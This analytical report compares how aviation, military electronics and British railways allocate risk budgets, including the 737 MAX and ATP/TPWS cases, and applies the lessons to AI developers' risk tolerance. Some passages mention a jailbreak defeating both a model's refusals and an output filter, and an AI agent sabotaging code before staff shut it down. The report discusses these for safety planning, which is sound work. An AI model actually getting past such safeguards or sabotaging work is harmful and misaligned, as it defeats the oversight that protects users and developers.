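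The rule compensates for the fact that nobody can test the numerical limit directly. The whole 787 fleet, at 3,000 hours per aircraft a year, would need about 300 years to fly a billion hours. A manufacturer can only multiply the failure rates of parts, which gives the right answer only if the parts fail independently. Suppose two sensors each fail once in 100,000 hours. If they are independent, both fail in the same hour once in ten billion hours. If they share a power supply that fails once in ten million hours, they fail together a thousand times as often, which is a hundred times the limit.

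The FAA therefore counts any set of failures as a single failure unless the manufacturer can show that they are independent. A manufacturer may dismiss a failure only if any experienced person would conclude that it simply would not occur, and it may not use probabilities to argue this. The JAA similarly held that a part's record of flying without failure, however long, "can never be enough" to dismiss a failure.

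European and American regulators extend this thinking to pairs of failures in which one can stay hidden for several flights. If a backup is in a hidden failed state a thousandth of the time, the main part may fail at most once in a million hours to keep the combined probability at one in a billion per hour. EASA limits both failures, so a manufacturer can't rely on an extremely reliable main part and rarely check the backup. The hidden failures may have a combined probability of at most 1 in 1,000, and the remaining failure may occur at most about once in 100,000 hours. The manufacturer must first show that adding more backup would be impractical.

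AI developers could adopt the single-failure rule without giving every threat model an equal share of their risk tolerance. A developer would assume that any one safeguard fails and ask whether a catastrophe could follow. For biological misuse, it might train the model to refuse dangerous requests and run a separate filter on the answers. If one jailbreak gets past both, the two safeguards count as one, and the developer needs another of a different kind. This test requires no estimate of baseline risk, so developers can apply it to misalignment, where estimates are close to guesses. It is still demanding, because a developer would have to show that its safeguards are independent, though they often rely on similar models and training data.

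### The Boeing 737 MAX

Neither rule protected the passengers of the Boeing 737 MAX, because Boeing had put the relevant failure in the wrong class. Lion Air flight 610 crashed into the sea off Indonesia on 29 October 2018, and Ethiopian Airlines flight 302 crashed on 10 March 2019. The crashes killed 189 and 157 people, 346 in total (Albright, *Case Study Lion Air 610*, 2019).

Boeing had fitted larger engines to the aircraft, which could make it unstable in some rare conditions. To counter this, it added software called the Maneuvering Characteristics Augmentation System (MCAS). When the nose pointed too high in manual flight with the flaps up, MCAS moved the horizontal stabiliser, a control surface on the tail, to push the nose down. MCAS used only one sensor to measure the nose's angle. If that sensor gave a false high reading, MCAS pushed the nose down when it should not have, and could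 do so repeatedly.

Indonesia's transport safety committee, the KNKT, investigated the first crash. Its *Aircraft Accident Investigation Report* (2019), as quoted by AirInsight, notes that Boeing extended MCAS to lower speeds during development and raised its maximum command to 2.5 degrees of stabiliser movement. Boeing classed unintended stabiliser movement in normal flight as Major, so it did not have to analyse the failure more rigorously. The rules allow a Major failure to happen ten thousand times as often as a catastrophic one. The current rule against single catastrophic failures also does not cover Major failures, so MCAS could still rely on one sensor.

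The guidance in force at the time arguably should have prevented this anyway. The FAA's *AC 25.1309-1A* (1988) set out a stricter principle than the current one, under which a single failure was not supposed to prevent safe flight or significantly reduce the crew's ability to cope. On a plain reading, that counts against a system that one faulty sensor can set off repeatedly.

Boeing based this class on FAA guidance that pilots would respond to a change in flight conditions within three seconds, but the Lion Air crew took longer, according to AirlineRatings' *Lion Air MAX report finds Boeing, airline, pilots contributed to tragedy*. The KNKT concluded that the assumed response time, together with the repeated activations, was wrong and inconsistent with a rating of Major. The House Transportation Committee's *Final Committee Report* describes a test during development in which a Boeing pilot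 took about ten seconds to respond to an MCAS malfunction and judged the result catastrophic.

In 2019 the US National Transportation Safety Board was similarly concerned that the pilots in both accidents had not reacted as Boeing's hazard assessments assumed. Its chairman, Robert Sumwalt, said the crews had faced several alarms and alerts at once, according to the Flight Safety Foundation. The classification was one of several causes. Cranfield University's *Lion Air Flight 610* (2019) notes that the Indonesian investigators listed nine contributing factors and thought the disaster would not have happened without several of them.

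The FAA considers it infeasible to estimate the probability of crew error, so a manufacturer may assume that pilots will always succeed at an action they can reasonably be expected to take. An engineer interviewed for The Columbian's *Independent report recommends changes after FAA's faulty 737 MAX risk assessment* recalled having to estimate the chance of pilot error for a different failure. The pilots he consulted gave wildly different figures, and he settled on 1 in 100. If a sensor failed once in 100,000 hours and pilots mishandled one failure in 100, the aircraft would crash from this cause once in ten million hours, which is a hundred times the rate allowed for catastrophic failures.

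After the crashes, a review board asked Boeing for fault trees for MCAS, which are diagrams that trace an accident back to the faults that could cause it. The FAA's *Technical Advisory Board on the Design Change to the B737 MAX* (2022) records that the board accepted a new integrated safety assessment dated August 2020. The 2024 guidance is also stricter about relying on crews. A manufacturer that does so must check that the warning appears, that pilots will recognise it and that they can act in time. If they can't, the manufacturer must change the aircraft.

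An AI developer takes the same risk when it rates a threat model as less than catastrophic because it expects people to step in. It might assume that staff will notice an AI agent sabotaging code and shut it down within minutes. If staff read hundreds of alerts a day, the assumption may be as wrong as Boeing's, and the threat model will have a loose limit or none. A reserve would not help, since the developer has already identified the danger. An ordinary safety margin would not cover a ten-thousandfold difference between classes. The developer would do better to test the assumption by staging an incident during a normal shift and timing the staff's response.

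## Military electronics: shares in proportion to predicted failure rates

American military radios, radars and missile controls of the 1950s ran on vacuum tubes and often broke down, so engineers had plenty of failure data, unlike aviation regulators, who were setting limits for failures too rare to count. In 1947 Cornell University and Aeronautical Radio, Inc. (ARINC) studied the failures of more than 100,000 tubes. Engineers used records like these to predict how often each subsystem of a new design would fail, then divided the system's permitted failure rate among the subsystems in proportion to the predictions.

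A failure here means only that equipment stops working during a mission, but the arithmetic is the same as for a risk budget. If a system stops whenever any one of its parts fails, its reliability (the probability that it works throughout the mission) is the product of its parts' reliabilities. A system of a hundred parts, each with 99% reliability, has a reliability of about 37%. If the parts fail at constant rates, the system's failure rate is the sum of theirs, much as small risks from separate threat models add up to a total.

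That sum doesn't determine how to divide the total. If a system can fail in ten ways, engineers can choose nine of the limits freely, and the tenth is whatever remains. Breipohl (1960), in *Determination of Required Component Reliability from System Reliability Requirements*, complained that engineers still set component requirements in an "arbitrarily and vaguely defined" way.

### The ARINC method

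ARINC Research Corporation, a subsidiary of Aeronautical Radio, developed a way to make those choices that ReliaSoft's *ARINC Allocation Model* still offers to engineers as software. The Department of Defense's *Electronic Reliability Design Handbook* (1998) sets it out in four steps:

1. Convert the reliability goal into the highest failure rate the system may have, λ*.
2. Predict each subsystem's failure rate, λᵢ, from past observation or estimation.
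3. Give each subsystem a weight equal to its predicted rate divided by the sum of all the predicted rates: wᵢ = λᵢ/Σλ.
4. Multiply the weight by the permitted total to get the subsystem's share: wᵢ × λ*.

This is the proportional-shares rule with failure rates in place of probabilities of catastrophe.

In the handbook's example, a system with three subsystems must have a reliability of 0.90 over a 20-hour mission. Solving e^(−20λ*) = 0.90 gives a permitted total failure rate, λ*, of about 0.0053 failures per hour, which the example rounds to 0.005.

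| Subsystem | Predicted failures per hour | Weight | Share (failures per hour) | Reliability required over 20 hours |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.003 | 0.375 | 0.001875 | 0.96 |
| 2 | 0.001 | 0.125 | 0.000625 | 0.99 |
| 3 | 0.004 | 0.5 | 0.0025 | 0.95 |

The predicted rates sum to 0.008, which is 1.6 times the permitted total, so every team must cut its failure rate by a factor of 1.6. Equal shares would give each subsystem 0.00167. Subsystem 2 would then need no work and leave part of its share unused, while subsystem 3 would have to cut its rate by a factor of 2.4.

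The shares are a starting point for design. If current technology cannot meet one, the Department of Defense tells engineers to keep changing the design and redividing the total until every subsystem has a limit it can meet. If that fails, they can buy better parts, use fewer parts, run them below their rated stress or add backups.

### Weighting by complexity and importance

An earlier method came from the Advisory Group on Reliability of Electronic Equipment (AGREE), which the Defense Department formed in August 1952, according to Bennett (1960). Reliability Analytics' *Reliability Allocation* dates the group's report to June 1957. AGREE counted the modules in each subsystem and allowed every module to cause the same number of system failures, so it didn't need a predicted failure rate for each subsystem. A module was a tube and the roughly 15 other parts that usually went with it.

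It then adjusted for importance, w, the probability that a subsystem's failure makes the whole system fail. With n modules in the subsystem, N in the system, a running time of t hours and a required system reliability of R*, the subsystem's permitted failure rate is n × (−ln R*) / (N × w × t). The 1998 handbook omits this method, but the 1988 edition, *MIL-HDBK-338-1A*, works an example with four subsystems, 300 modules, a four-hour mission and a reliability goal of 0.9. The third subsystem has 200 modules and an importance of 80%. The fourth has a quarter as many modules and a quarter of the importance, so both may fail about once every 45 hours. The first, with 20 modules and an importance of 70%, may fail about once every 398 hours.

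Setting limits by module count has an advantage over setting them by predicted failure rate, because a careless design does not get a looser limit. A more complicated design still does, however, and the other teams' limits become tighter. In Reliability Analytics' example, four subsystems of 20 modules must each average 152 hours between failures. If one team doubles its modules, its requirement drops to 95 hours and everyone else's rises to 190.

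AI developers could apply the importance factor to safeguards. If one filter's failure would rarely lead to catastrophe because two others back it up, the developer can let it fail more often than a filter that works alone. Module counts transfer less well, because a radar with more parts has more ways to fail, while an attacker who must complete more steps is usually less likely to succeed.

### Improving only the weakest subsystems

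The Department of Defense handbook also has a method that minimises total effort. It starts from each subsystem's present reliability and assumes that raising reliability from one given level to another takes the same effort in every subsystem. The plan that takes the least effort is then to raise the weakest subsystems to a common level and leave the rest unchanged.

In its example, subsystems A, B and C have reliabilities of 0.90, 0.80 and 0.85. Together they give a system reliability of 0.612, and the target is 0.70. Improving B alone would mean raising it to 0.915, above both A and C. If B and C are both improved, each needs to reach only 0.882, since 0.882 × 0.882 × 0.90 = 0.70. That is still below A, so A needs no work. Proportional shares would instead require raising A to about 0.926, B to 0.850 and C to 0.889, so A would have to improve even though B would remain well below it.

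The minimum-effort method starts from an equal split and adjusts it for subsystems that already exceed their share. An equal split would require a reliability of 0.888 from each subsystem. A already does better than that, so the method relaxes the requirement for B and C to 0.882. For an AI developer with baseline risks of 3%, 2% and 0.2% and a tolerance of 1%, the same approach would leave the smallest risk alone and reduce each of the others to 0.4%. Proportional shares would require reducing the 0.2% risk to about 0.04%, which might use up scarce specialists for a gain of 0.16 percentage points.

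The method's weak point is its assumption of identical effort. Afzali (2010) credits the method to Albert and relaxes that assumption in *Albert's reliability allocation technique with relaxed assumption on effort function*.

### What goes wrong with proportional shares

Proportional shares also ignore differences in effort. In an example in *MIL-HDBK-338-1A*, a weapon has three subsystems with reliabilities of 0.95, 0.95 and 0.97, and needs 0.90 overall. Raising the first to 0.98 costs $16,500, raising the second only to 0.96 costs $20,000, and raising the third to 0.98 costs $25,000. The cheapest way to meet the goal is to improve only the first. Proportional shares would require about 0.96, 0.96 and 0.976, and the nearest levels on the price list that meet the goal cost $46,000, almost three times as much.

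Breipohl noted that some devices improve with better materials and stricter quality control, and others with more development staff. A third group has to wait for basic research, so extra money achieves little on the project's schedule. Misalignment may belong in that group. Jones, in *High Reliability at Minimum Cost*, models cost as proportional to 1/(failure rate)ᵃ, where a measures how hard improvement is. If a is 1, halving the failure rate doubles the cost, and if a is 3, it multiplies the cost by eight. The ARINC formula has no term for a, so its proportional shares are the cheapest division only if difficulty happens to rise in step with baseline risk.

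The rule also gives the loosest limit to the worst performer. In the ARINC example, subsystem 3 is allowed to fail four times as often as subsystem 2. The Department of Defense considers this reasonable when the weaker subsystem is complex and has always been unreliable. But a predicted failure rate can be high because a subsystem has more to do or because it was badly designed, and the rule treats both cases the same. It also discourages early improvements. If a team finds a better part before the predictions are due, its predicted rate falls and so does its share, while a team that waits until afterward can count the same improvement toward its target. An AI developer using this rule would need to fix the date and the list of existing safeguards for every baseline, or its teams would have a reason to delay improvements.

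Teams can also gain by exaggerating their predicted failure rates. If the team for subsystem 1 predicts 0.006 failures per hour when it expects 0.003, the predictions sum to 0.011 and the team's share rises from 0.001875 to about 0.0027. It then needs to cut its real failure rate by only 9%, instead of 37.5%, while the other two teams must now cut theirs by a factor of 2.2. If all three teams double their predictions, the shares return to where they started. An honest team gets a smaller share whenever the others exaggerate.

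Military engineers had some protection against this. According to *Appendix D* of a National Academies volume, the Radio Corporation of America published mathematical models for estimating component failure rates, and these led to MIL-HDBK-217, which became the mandatory standard for prediction. A customer could therefore check a contractor's figure against a common method. AI developers have no equivalent for misalignment, and the staff who know most about a threat model often have targets that depend on the estimate.

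Honest prediction errors also cause trouble. If subsystem 2 fails at 0.003 per hour, three times the prediction, its team needs a 4.8-fold cut to meet its share. This makes the division expensive, but it need not make the system unsafe, because the Department of Defense uses representative tests to judge whether equipment meets its requirement and does not accept predictions as proof. Such testing is practical for subsystem 1, whose share amounts to one failure in about 533 hours. Engineers running ten units at once would accumulate that many hours in less than three days, though they would need several times as long for a firm result.

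An AI developer has no such test, and it often estimates residual risk with the same model that produced the baseline. If that model understates biological risk by a factor of three, a reported residual risk of 0.2% is actually 0.6%, and no later test is likely to reveal the error.

One bad estimate also changes every other team's limit. Suppose a developer tolerates a total risk of 1% and estimates baseline risks of 2% for biological misuse and 3% for cyber misuse. If it estimates misalignment risk at 1%, the biological team's share is 0.33%. If it estimates misalignment risk at 10%, the biological team's share drops to 0.13%, even though the estimate for biological misuse hasn't changed. Misalignment's own share rises from 0.17% to 0.67%, so the rule permits more misalignment risk when the developer's estimate of it is higher. Published estimates of AI baseline risk disagree widely, so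 a swing of this size is plausible.

Military engineers who lacked failure data could use expert judgement instead. In the feasibility-of-objectives technique, also in the Department of Defense handbook, engineers score each subsystem from 1 to 10 on intricacy, immaturity of the technology, running time and harshness of the environment. They multiply the four scores and divide the permitted failure rate in proportion to the products. In the handbook's example, a missile-like system is permitted 878 failures per million hours. Guidance scores 10 × 10 × 5 × 5 = 2,500 out of a total of 7,720 and gets a share of 284, while the structure scores 640 and gets 73. The method gives less developed technology a larger share of the permitted failures, which partly allows for the difficulty of making it reliable. But the scores are opinions on an arbitrary scale, and raising guidance's running-time score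 from 5 to 10 would double its product. Cruz (2016), in *Applicability and Limitations of Reliability Allocation Methods*, warns that engineers who use such techniques without understanding their assumptions can get unrealistic results.

### When proportional shares work

Many of these objections are weaker for equipment built from familiar parts. Engineers have field records for the parts, so predictions are harder to inflate and usually more accurate. Improvements may cost about the same across subsystems that use the same kinds of component. The method also doesn't require estimates of those costs, which helps early in a project, when engineers know what they plan to build but have not priced the alternatives.

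The rule also looks fair to the teams that have to meet the limits, because every team must improve, and by the same factor. The effort can still differ, since the same factor of improvement can take one team a month and another several years.

Proportional shares also avoid the counting problem that affects equal shares. If engineers split subsystem 3 into two units with predicted rates of 0.002 each, each unit gets a limit of 0.00125, their combined limit is still 0.0025, and the limits for subsystems 1 and 2 don't change. An AI developer could likewise split a threat model without tightening the other limits, as long as the baselines for the parts still added up to the original baseline.

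The Department of Defense notes that engineers can repeat the division at each lower level, from subsystem to module to component. A developer could therefore set each threat model's share by another rule and use proportional shares within a single threat model. Cyber misuse is probably the best candidate, because criminals carry out many kinds of attack and estimators can check their baselines against past incidents. The same team would own all the smaller shares, so it would gain little by inflating one baseline relative to the others.

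## Train protection in Britain: spending where a pound removes most risk

Proportional shares ignore what it costs to reduce each risk. A safety manager who counts the cost will spend wherever a pound removes the most risk, and Britain's railways provide a well-documented test of that idea. In 1995 the government declined to fit the whole network with a system that stops trains from running past red signals, because it cost too much for each life it would save. Two fatal crashes followed, both after a driver passed a red signal. The decision followed the ALARP test, which resembles equal marginal cost but differs from it in several ways.

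### What "reasonably practicable" means

The test comes from *Edwards v National Coal Board*, which the Court of Appeal decided in 1949 after a fall from the side of a mine road killed a miner named Edwards. According to CASCAIDr's *Edwards v National Coal Board* (2017), the Coal Mines Act 1911 required mine owners to make the roof and sides of every underground road secure. An owner who failed was liable unless he could prove that preventing the failure had not been reasonably practicable. Lord Justice Asquith held that the owner must weigh the risk against the money, time and trouble of averting it, and may refuse a measure only if the two are grossly out of proportion, "the risk being insignificant in relation to the sacrifice".

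The Health and Safety at Work etc. Act 1974 applies the same wording to employers generally. The Office of Rail and Road (ORR), which regulates railway safety, explains how that wording applies today in *Assessing the costs and benefits of health and safety interventions in rail* (2025). A rail company must adopt a safety measure unless it can show that the cost is grossly disproportionate to the safety benefit, so a measure that costs somewhat more than it is worth is still compulsory.

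The Health and Safety Executive (HSE), the national regulator of workplace safety, drew up the nuclear industry's upper and lower limits on the yearly risk to a member of the public, which are 1 in 10,000 and 1 in a million. HSE's *Reducing Risks, Protecting People* (2001) extended the framework to other industries. Workers have a looser upper limit of 1 in 1,000. Above the upper limit, the operator must reduce the risk whatever the cost or stop the activity. HSE cautioned in 1992 that the limits need not be identical in every industry. The limits also apply to the risk that one person faces, whereas an AI developer's risk tolerance applies to the chance of a single event that could kill thousands.

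The railway compares risks with costs by converting deaths into money, using the value of preventing a fatality. This value, £2,467,000 in 2024, comes mainly from surveys of what people would pay to reduce their own risk of dying. A measure that would prevent one death every ten years is therefore worth about £247,000 a year.

No court has said how large a disproportion must be to count as gross. ORR cites a rule of thumb from HSE's evidence to the 1987 inquiry into the Sizewell B nuclear power station. Under that rule, a company can refuse a measure that costs more than three times its benefit when workers are at risk, more than twice when the risk to the public is low, and more than ten times when it is high. At the 2024 value of preventing a death, the limits per death prevented are £7.4 million for workers, £4.9 million for the public at low risk and £24.7 million for the public at high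 risk. Transport for London and ScotRail typically use a factor of three. ORR also supports a larger factor where one event, such as a derailment, could kill many people.

Companies seldom do numerical cost-benefit analyses. They follow industry standards for routine decisions, and only about half the organisations that ORR interviewed could give an example of such an analysis. ORR reserves the method for novel or complex cases and does not accept it as the only argument.

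### The price of Automatic Train Protection

On 12 December 1988 a commuter train ran into the back of another near Clapham Junction in south London, killing 35 people. A wiring error had kept signal WF138 from turning red. The inquiry report, reproduced in JESIP's *Clapham Rail Crash* (2022), includes diagrams of the signal's circuits. Anthony Hidden, the barrister who led the inquiry, made dozens of recommendations. The Independent reported that number 46 was for Automatic Train Protection (ATP), which links a train's brakes to the signals and stops a train that passes a red one. ATP would not have prevented the Clapham crash, because the signal there was not red, so Hidden was recommending it to prevent a different kind of accident.

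British Rail tried ATP on two lines, found that it worked, and estimated the cost of fitting it across the whole network. According to StrategicRISK, a magazine for risk managers, the cost was £750 million, far more than Hidden had expected, and the system would have saved about 50 lives. That came to about £14 million a life, when the railway was willing to pay about £2 million and road planners about £700,000. David Maidment, who worked in British Rail's safety directorate, gives the same £14 million in his memoir *The Toss of a Coin*. BBC News (1999) reported that the Department of Transport's estimate was by then about £17 million a life.

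In March 1995 the transport secretary, Brian Mawhinney, told Parliament that the costs of fitting ATP everywhere far outweighed the benefits (Hansard, 1995). He said that accidents ATP would prevent accounted for only about 3% of deaths and injuries on the railway, excluding trespassers and suicides, and that the government's safety advisers believed other safety spending would save more lives. A simple device to remind drivers stopped at a red signal not to set off could deliver up to a quarter of ATP's benefit.

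Mawhinney accepted that ATP might be justified on parts of the network. That July, according to Hansard, the opposition politician Michael Meacher argued that fitting the busiest 30% of the network would cover 80% of passenger miles. If cost is proportional to track length and risk to passenger miles, which is only roughly true, Meacher's figures imply that the average of £14 million per life saved combines about £5 million on the busy lines with £49 million on the rest.

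The railway chose a cheaper device than Automatic Train Protection (ATP). The Train Protection and Warning System (TPWS) brakes a train that approaches certain red signals too fast or passes them. Hansard (1997) records a plan to install it first where Railtrack, which then owned the tracks, judged the risk of accidents from passing red signals to be greatest. BBC News put its cost at £4.6 million to £6.5 million for each life saved. By 2002 the industry expected TPWS to remove over 80% of the risk that ATP would remove, according to Hansard (2002).

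Suppose ATP would save 100 lives at £17 million each, or £1.7 billion in total, and TPWS would save 80 of them for between £370 million and £520 million. Choosing ATP over TPWS would then save 20 more lives for an extra £1.18 billion to £1.33 billion, or £59 million to £67 million each. The estimates come from different years and the 80% is a round number, but no plausible correction would bring the cost of each additional life saved near £2 million.

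Whether ATP passes the ALARP test also depends on the alternative. Compared with doing nothing, ATP cost seven to eight and a half times what the railway would pay per life saved. It therefore fails if the limit is three times that value, but passes if the limit is the factor of ten that HSE suggested for high public risk. Compared with TPWS, ATP cost about 30 times the accepted value for each extra life saved, so it fails under either limit.

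### Southall and Ladbroke Grove

In September 1997 an express passed a red signal at Southall in west London and hit a freight train, killing seven people. The express belonged to the Great Western fleet on which British Rail had tried out ATP, but the equipment was not in use that day. Brightmine's *The future for UK train protection systems* notes that the crash gave Great Western the incentive to bring its pilot system into full operation. In October 1999 a commuter train passed a red signal at Ladbroke Grove, outside Paddington station, and collided with an express, killing 31. StrategicRISK argues that this second crash would never have happened if the railway had installed ATP everywhere after the trials.

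These crashes are weaker evidence against the 1995 decision than they seem, because a calculation about rare accidents can be right even if one happens. British Rail had expected ATP to save about 50 lives, and the two crashes killed 38 people in just over two years, which suggests that the estimate was low. But even if the true figure were 100, ATP would have cost £7.5 million per life saved, nearly four times the accepted value.

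The delay is a more serious criticism. The case for rejecting ATP depended on the railway spending its money on something better. TPWS was due to go into service from early 1998, but more than four years after Mawhinney's statement neither system was in place to stop the train at Ladbroke Grove. Regulations made in 1999 required companies to fit ATP where reasonably practicable and TPWS everywhere else by the end of 2003.

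Lord Cullen, a judge, and John Uff, an engineer and barrister, led a joint inquiry into train protection. Their report found little evidence of long-term planning behind the previous 20 years of decisions, according to Brightmine. Railway Gazette's *Law may impose ETCS in Britain* reported that the inquiry recommended full ATP by 2008 on every route where trains exceed 160 km/h. High-speed crashes kill more people, so ATP saves more lives per mile on those routes. But the recommendation probably still meant spending more per life saved than ministers had accepted in 1995.

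The railway still makes such choices. After two trains collided at Salisbury, accident investigators asked Network Rail, Railtrack's successor, to reconsider a decision not to modify existing TPWS equipment. *Assessing the costs and benefits of health and safety interventions in rail* (Godfrey and Hines, 2026), a follow-up letter from ORR, reports that Network Rail again found the changes not reasonably practicable. After two other accidents, Network Rail used the same method and accepted recommendations to cut back trackside trees.

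### Why the last unit should cost the same everywhere

Suppose an organisation faces two hazards. Removing the last unit of risk cost it m₁ pounds for the first hazard and m₂ pounds for the second, where m₁ is smaller. If it moves x pounds from the second hazard to the first, risk from the second rises by x/m₂ and risk from the first falls by x/m₁. Since m₁ is smaller, the fall exceeds the rise, so total risk drops with no change in total spending.

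By Maidment's figures, some recommendations from the inquiry into the 1987 King's Cross station fire cost over £100 million for each life saved. Spending £100 million on ATP instead, at £14 million a life, would have saved about seven lives and given up at most one. Spending it on TPWS would have saved between 15 and 22.

An organisation can keep gaining from this move until m₁ equals m₂. Each move raises the cost of further reducing the hazard that is cheaper to reduce, because the easiest measures run out, and lowers that cost for the other hazard. The organisation wants to minimise C₁(s₁) + C₂(s₂), where C is the cost of holding a hazard down to its share s, and s₁ + s₂ equals the risk tolerance B. Replacing s₂ with B − s₁ and setting the derivative to zero gives C₁′(s₁) = C₂′(s₂), so the two cost curves have the same slope at the best split.

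Suppose two hazards share a tolerance of 0.6%, and the cost of holding each one down is inversely proportional to its share, so that halving the share doubles the cost. Holding hazard 1 to 0.1% costs £10 million, and holding hazard 2 to 0.1% costs £40 million. Equal shares of 0.3% cost £3.3 million and £13.3 million, or £16.7 million in total. Shares of 0.2% and 0.4% cost £5 million and £10 million, or £15 million in total, and the last hundredth of a percentage point of reduction costs about £250,000 for each hazard. Hazard 2 is four times as expensive to hold to a given level, but its share is only twice as large, because the cheapest shares under this cost curve are proportional to the square root of cost. Other cost curves give different shares. If each tenfold cut in a hazard's risk has a fixed price, the cheapest shares are proportional to that price.

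The argument depends on diminishing returns. If the second million spent on a hazard achieves more than the first, as it might with research that is useful only once finished, the point where the slopes match could be the worst division instead of the best. Some hazards should get no money, because even the first unit of risk removed there would cost more than the last unit removed elsewhere. Large projects also can't be bought in parts. The railway could not buy half of ATP's software, so it had to compare the extra cost of moving from one option to the next, as it did with TPWS and ATP.

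### How ALARP differs

ALARP sets a price for reducing risk, and the total risk follows from that price. If a railway used one value for a life and one disproportion factor for every hazard, the marginal cost of saving a life would be the same across hazards. But nobody would have chosen the total risk, which would fall whenever safety equipment became cheaper or the value of a life went up. Under a fixed tolerance, the total is set first, and the price is the cost of the last unit of risk reduction needed to meet it.

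An AI developer that met its 1% tolerance would therefore still have to look for further risk reductions under ALARP. Suppose a catastrophe would kill 10,000 people. Cutting its yearly probability by a hundredth of a percentage point would prevent one death a year on average. Using the railway's value for preventing a death, multiplied by ten, the developer would have to pay up to £24.7 million a year for that cut. If the catastrophe would kill a million people, the figure is about £2.5 billion. It is uncertain whether the railway's value applies to disasters on that scale. *Evaluating train protection systems* (Riddington, Beck and Cowie, 2004), which grew out of work for the joint inquiry, discusses why the value of a life might differ between kinds of incident.

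The varying factors also make the marginal cost of saving a life unequal by design. A company may stop spending on worker safety at £7.4 million per life saved, while spending up to £24.7 million per life saved on passengers at high risk. Moving £24.7 million from the most expensive passenger measure to worker safety would save about three more workers and one fewer passenger.

The limit on individual risk applies regardless of cost. If track workers on one line faced a yearly risk of death of 1 in 500, the company would have to bring it below 1 in 1,000 or stop the work, even if the reduction cost £100 million per life saved and safety measures elsewhere cost only £5 million per life. Equalising marginal costs would not guarantee any individual such a limit.

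ALARP also applies to each risk and each measure separately. ORR states that the law does not let a company offset one risk against another, so a railway cannot use overspending on signals to justify skipping a cheap fix for platform falls. The "globally at least equivalent" principle would permit that trade. HSE makes a narrow exception when a measure creates new risk from the same hazard, which the company subtracts from the measure's benefit.

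Judging safety measures one at a time makes the result depend on their order. Maidment recalls that banning smoking at underground and enclosed stations halved the fire risk that British Rail had identified. By the time the railway reached recommendation 118 from the King's Cross inquiry, earlier measures had left no risk for it to control. Had the railway assessed that recommendation first, it might have justified its cost. An AI developer would face the same problem with overlapping safeguards, since a filter on a model's answers removes much less risk once the model reliably refuses dangerous requests. Choosing the best set of measures as a whole avoids this problem but requires estimates for every combination.

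### American spending on saving lives

Tammy Tengs and John Graham, then both working on risk at Harvard, asked what a whole country would gain by applying the logic of equal marginal cost. In *Five-hundred life-saving interventions and their cost-effectiveness*, Tengs and colleagues (1995) used published economic analyses to calculate the net cost per year of life saved for 587 American measures, from medical treatment to pollution control. The median was $42,000 overall, $19,000 for medical treatments, $48,000 for injury prevention and $2.8 million for control of toxic substances.

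In *The Opportunity Costs of Haphazard Social Investments in Life-Saving* (1996), Tengs and Graham also estimated national spending and lives saved for 185 of these measures. They concluded that moving the same money from expensive measures to cheap ones would save many more people. According to a summary for NCPA, an American think tank, controls on radioactive emissions from phosphorus plants cost $2.8 million a year and save at most one life a decade, which is $5.4 million for each year of life. At the median cost of injury prevention, $2.8 million buys about 58 years of life, compared with about half a year from the phosphorus controls.

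The comparison assumes that more injury prevention could be bought at the median price, but the next project is likely to cost more than the typical past one. The legal scholar Lisa Heinzerling had other objections. *Five-Hundred Life-Saving Interventions* points out that Tengs and Graham counted only lives, so an environmental rule got no credit for preventing illness or protecting wildlife. Heinzerling also considered their judgments about whose life is worth saving controversial, and accused Graham of encouraging the false reading that their data showed federal regulations amounted to "statistical murder".

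Some of that criticism is weaker when the aim is to stay within a tolerance for catastrophe. The developer has already chosen a single harm to count, so leaving out other benefits is less of a distortion. The criticism becomes somewhat stronger again if the catastrophes differ greatly in size.

### Several catastrophes at once

Equalising marginal costs, like most cost-benefit analysis, assumes small steps. The usual test approves each project whose benefit exceeds its cost. In *Averting Catastrophes* (2015), Ian Martin and Robert Pindyck found that this test can give the wrong answer when a society faces several dangers, each of which would destroy a large part of its wealth and cost a great deal to prevent.

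Suppose a government faces three identical catastrophes. Preventing any one of them, considered alone, is worth a permanent 30% cut in consumption and requires a cut of only 20%. If the government judged them one by one, it would prevent all three.

Martin and Pindyck's model can be used to score a whole set of catastrophes to prevent. If an extra pound is worth a quarter as much to a person whose consumption has doubled, the best set has the highest value of (1 + the sum of w/(1 − w)) × (the product of (1 − t)), taken over the catastrophes in the set. For each catastrophe, w is the fraction of consumption society would give up to prevent that catastrophe alone, and t is the fraction that preventing it would cost.

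| Catastrophes prevented | Score | Most that society would give up | Actual cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 1.00 | 0% | 0% |
| One | 1.14 | 30% | 20% |
| Two | 1.19 | 46% | 36% |
| Three | 1.17 | 56% | 49% |

Preventing two of the three catastrophes is best, though preventing all three is still better than preventing none. Paying to prevent two leaves society poorer, so giving up more consumption hurts more. Preventing the third would raise what people are willing to pay by about ten percentage points and the cost by about thirteen. Because the three are identical, assessing each one separately would not show which to leave out.

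When the costs are small, the interaction nearly disappears and measures can be tested one at a time. A single developer's safety budget is tiny compared with a country's consumption, so the interaction hardly affects a decision to hire ten more biologists. It could matter to governments weighing measures that would slow the whole economy. A developer faces a similar problem when safety requires giving up capabilities. Holding back coding ability, long-running agents or scientific research might seem acceptable in each case, but a company that held back all three might have little left to sell.

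### Who bears the remaining risk, and who estimates the cost

Equalising marginal cost leaves some people exposed because protecting them is expensive. Nexus, which runs the Tyne and Wear Metro, considered re-engineering its escalators to reduce accidents but found the cost grossly disproportionate, as most of the injuries were minor. According to ORR, it spent the money instead on an education programme aimed at people carrying luggage, vulnerable passengers and people who had been drinking. Passengers who still fall may not accept that the money did more good elsewhere as a reason for leaving the escalators unchanged. Similarly, fitting ATP only to busy lines would have left passengers on quiet lines with less protection.

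One reply is that most people use many services and gain overall when each pound goes further. That holds if roughly the same people face all the hazards. The reply is weaker for trains, because busy and quiet lines carry different commuters, than for a pandemic or a runaway AI system, either of which would threaten nearly everyone. Cyberattacks may be an exception, since an attack on one hospital or power grid harms people in a particular place. For such cases ALARP's ceiling is a better reply, because it guarantees everyone a minimum of protection before cost is considered. A developer could copy it by capping each threat model's share of the tolerance and allocating the rest according to marginal cost. The cap would raise total cost whenever it limited a share.

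Cost estimates also tend to come from the organisation that would have to pay. British Rail produced the £750 million estimate that led ministers to reject ATP. Mawhinney said that Railtrack and the government's Health and Safety Commission had both found British Rail's report thorough, but Railtrack was the less independent of the two because it stood to bear part of the cost.

The law gives some protection against exaggerated costs, because since *Edwards* the owner has had to prove gross disproportion. The disproportion factor adds more. If a measure's true cost equals its benefit, an owner facing a factor of three must exaggerate the cost more than threefold to avoid the measure. Equalising marginal cost gives no such protection. In the invented example above, if the team for hazard 1 reported double its true costs, its share would rise from 0.2% to about 0.25%, and the other team's would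 shrink by the same amount.

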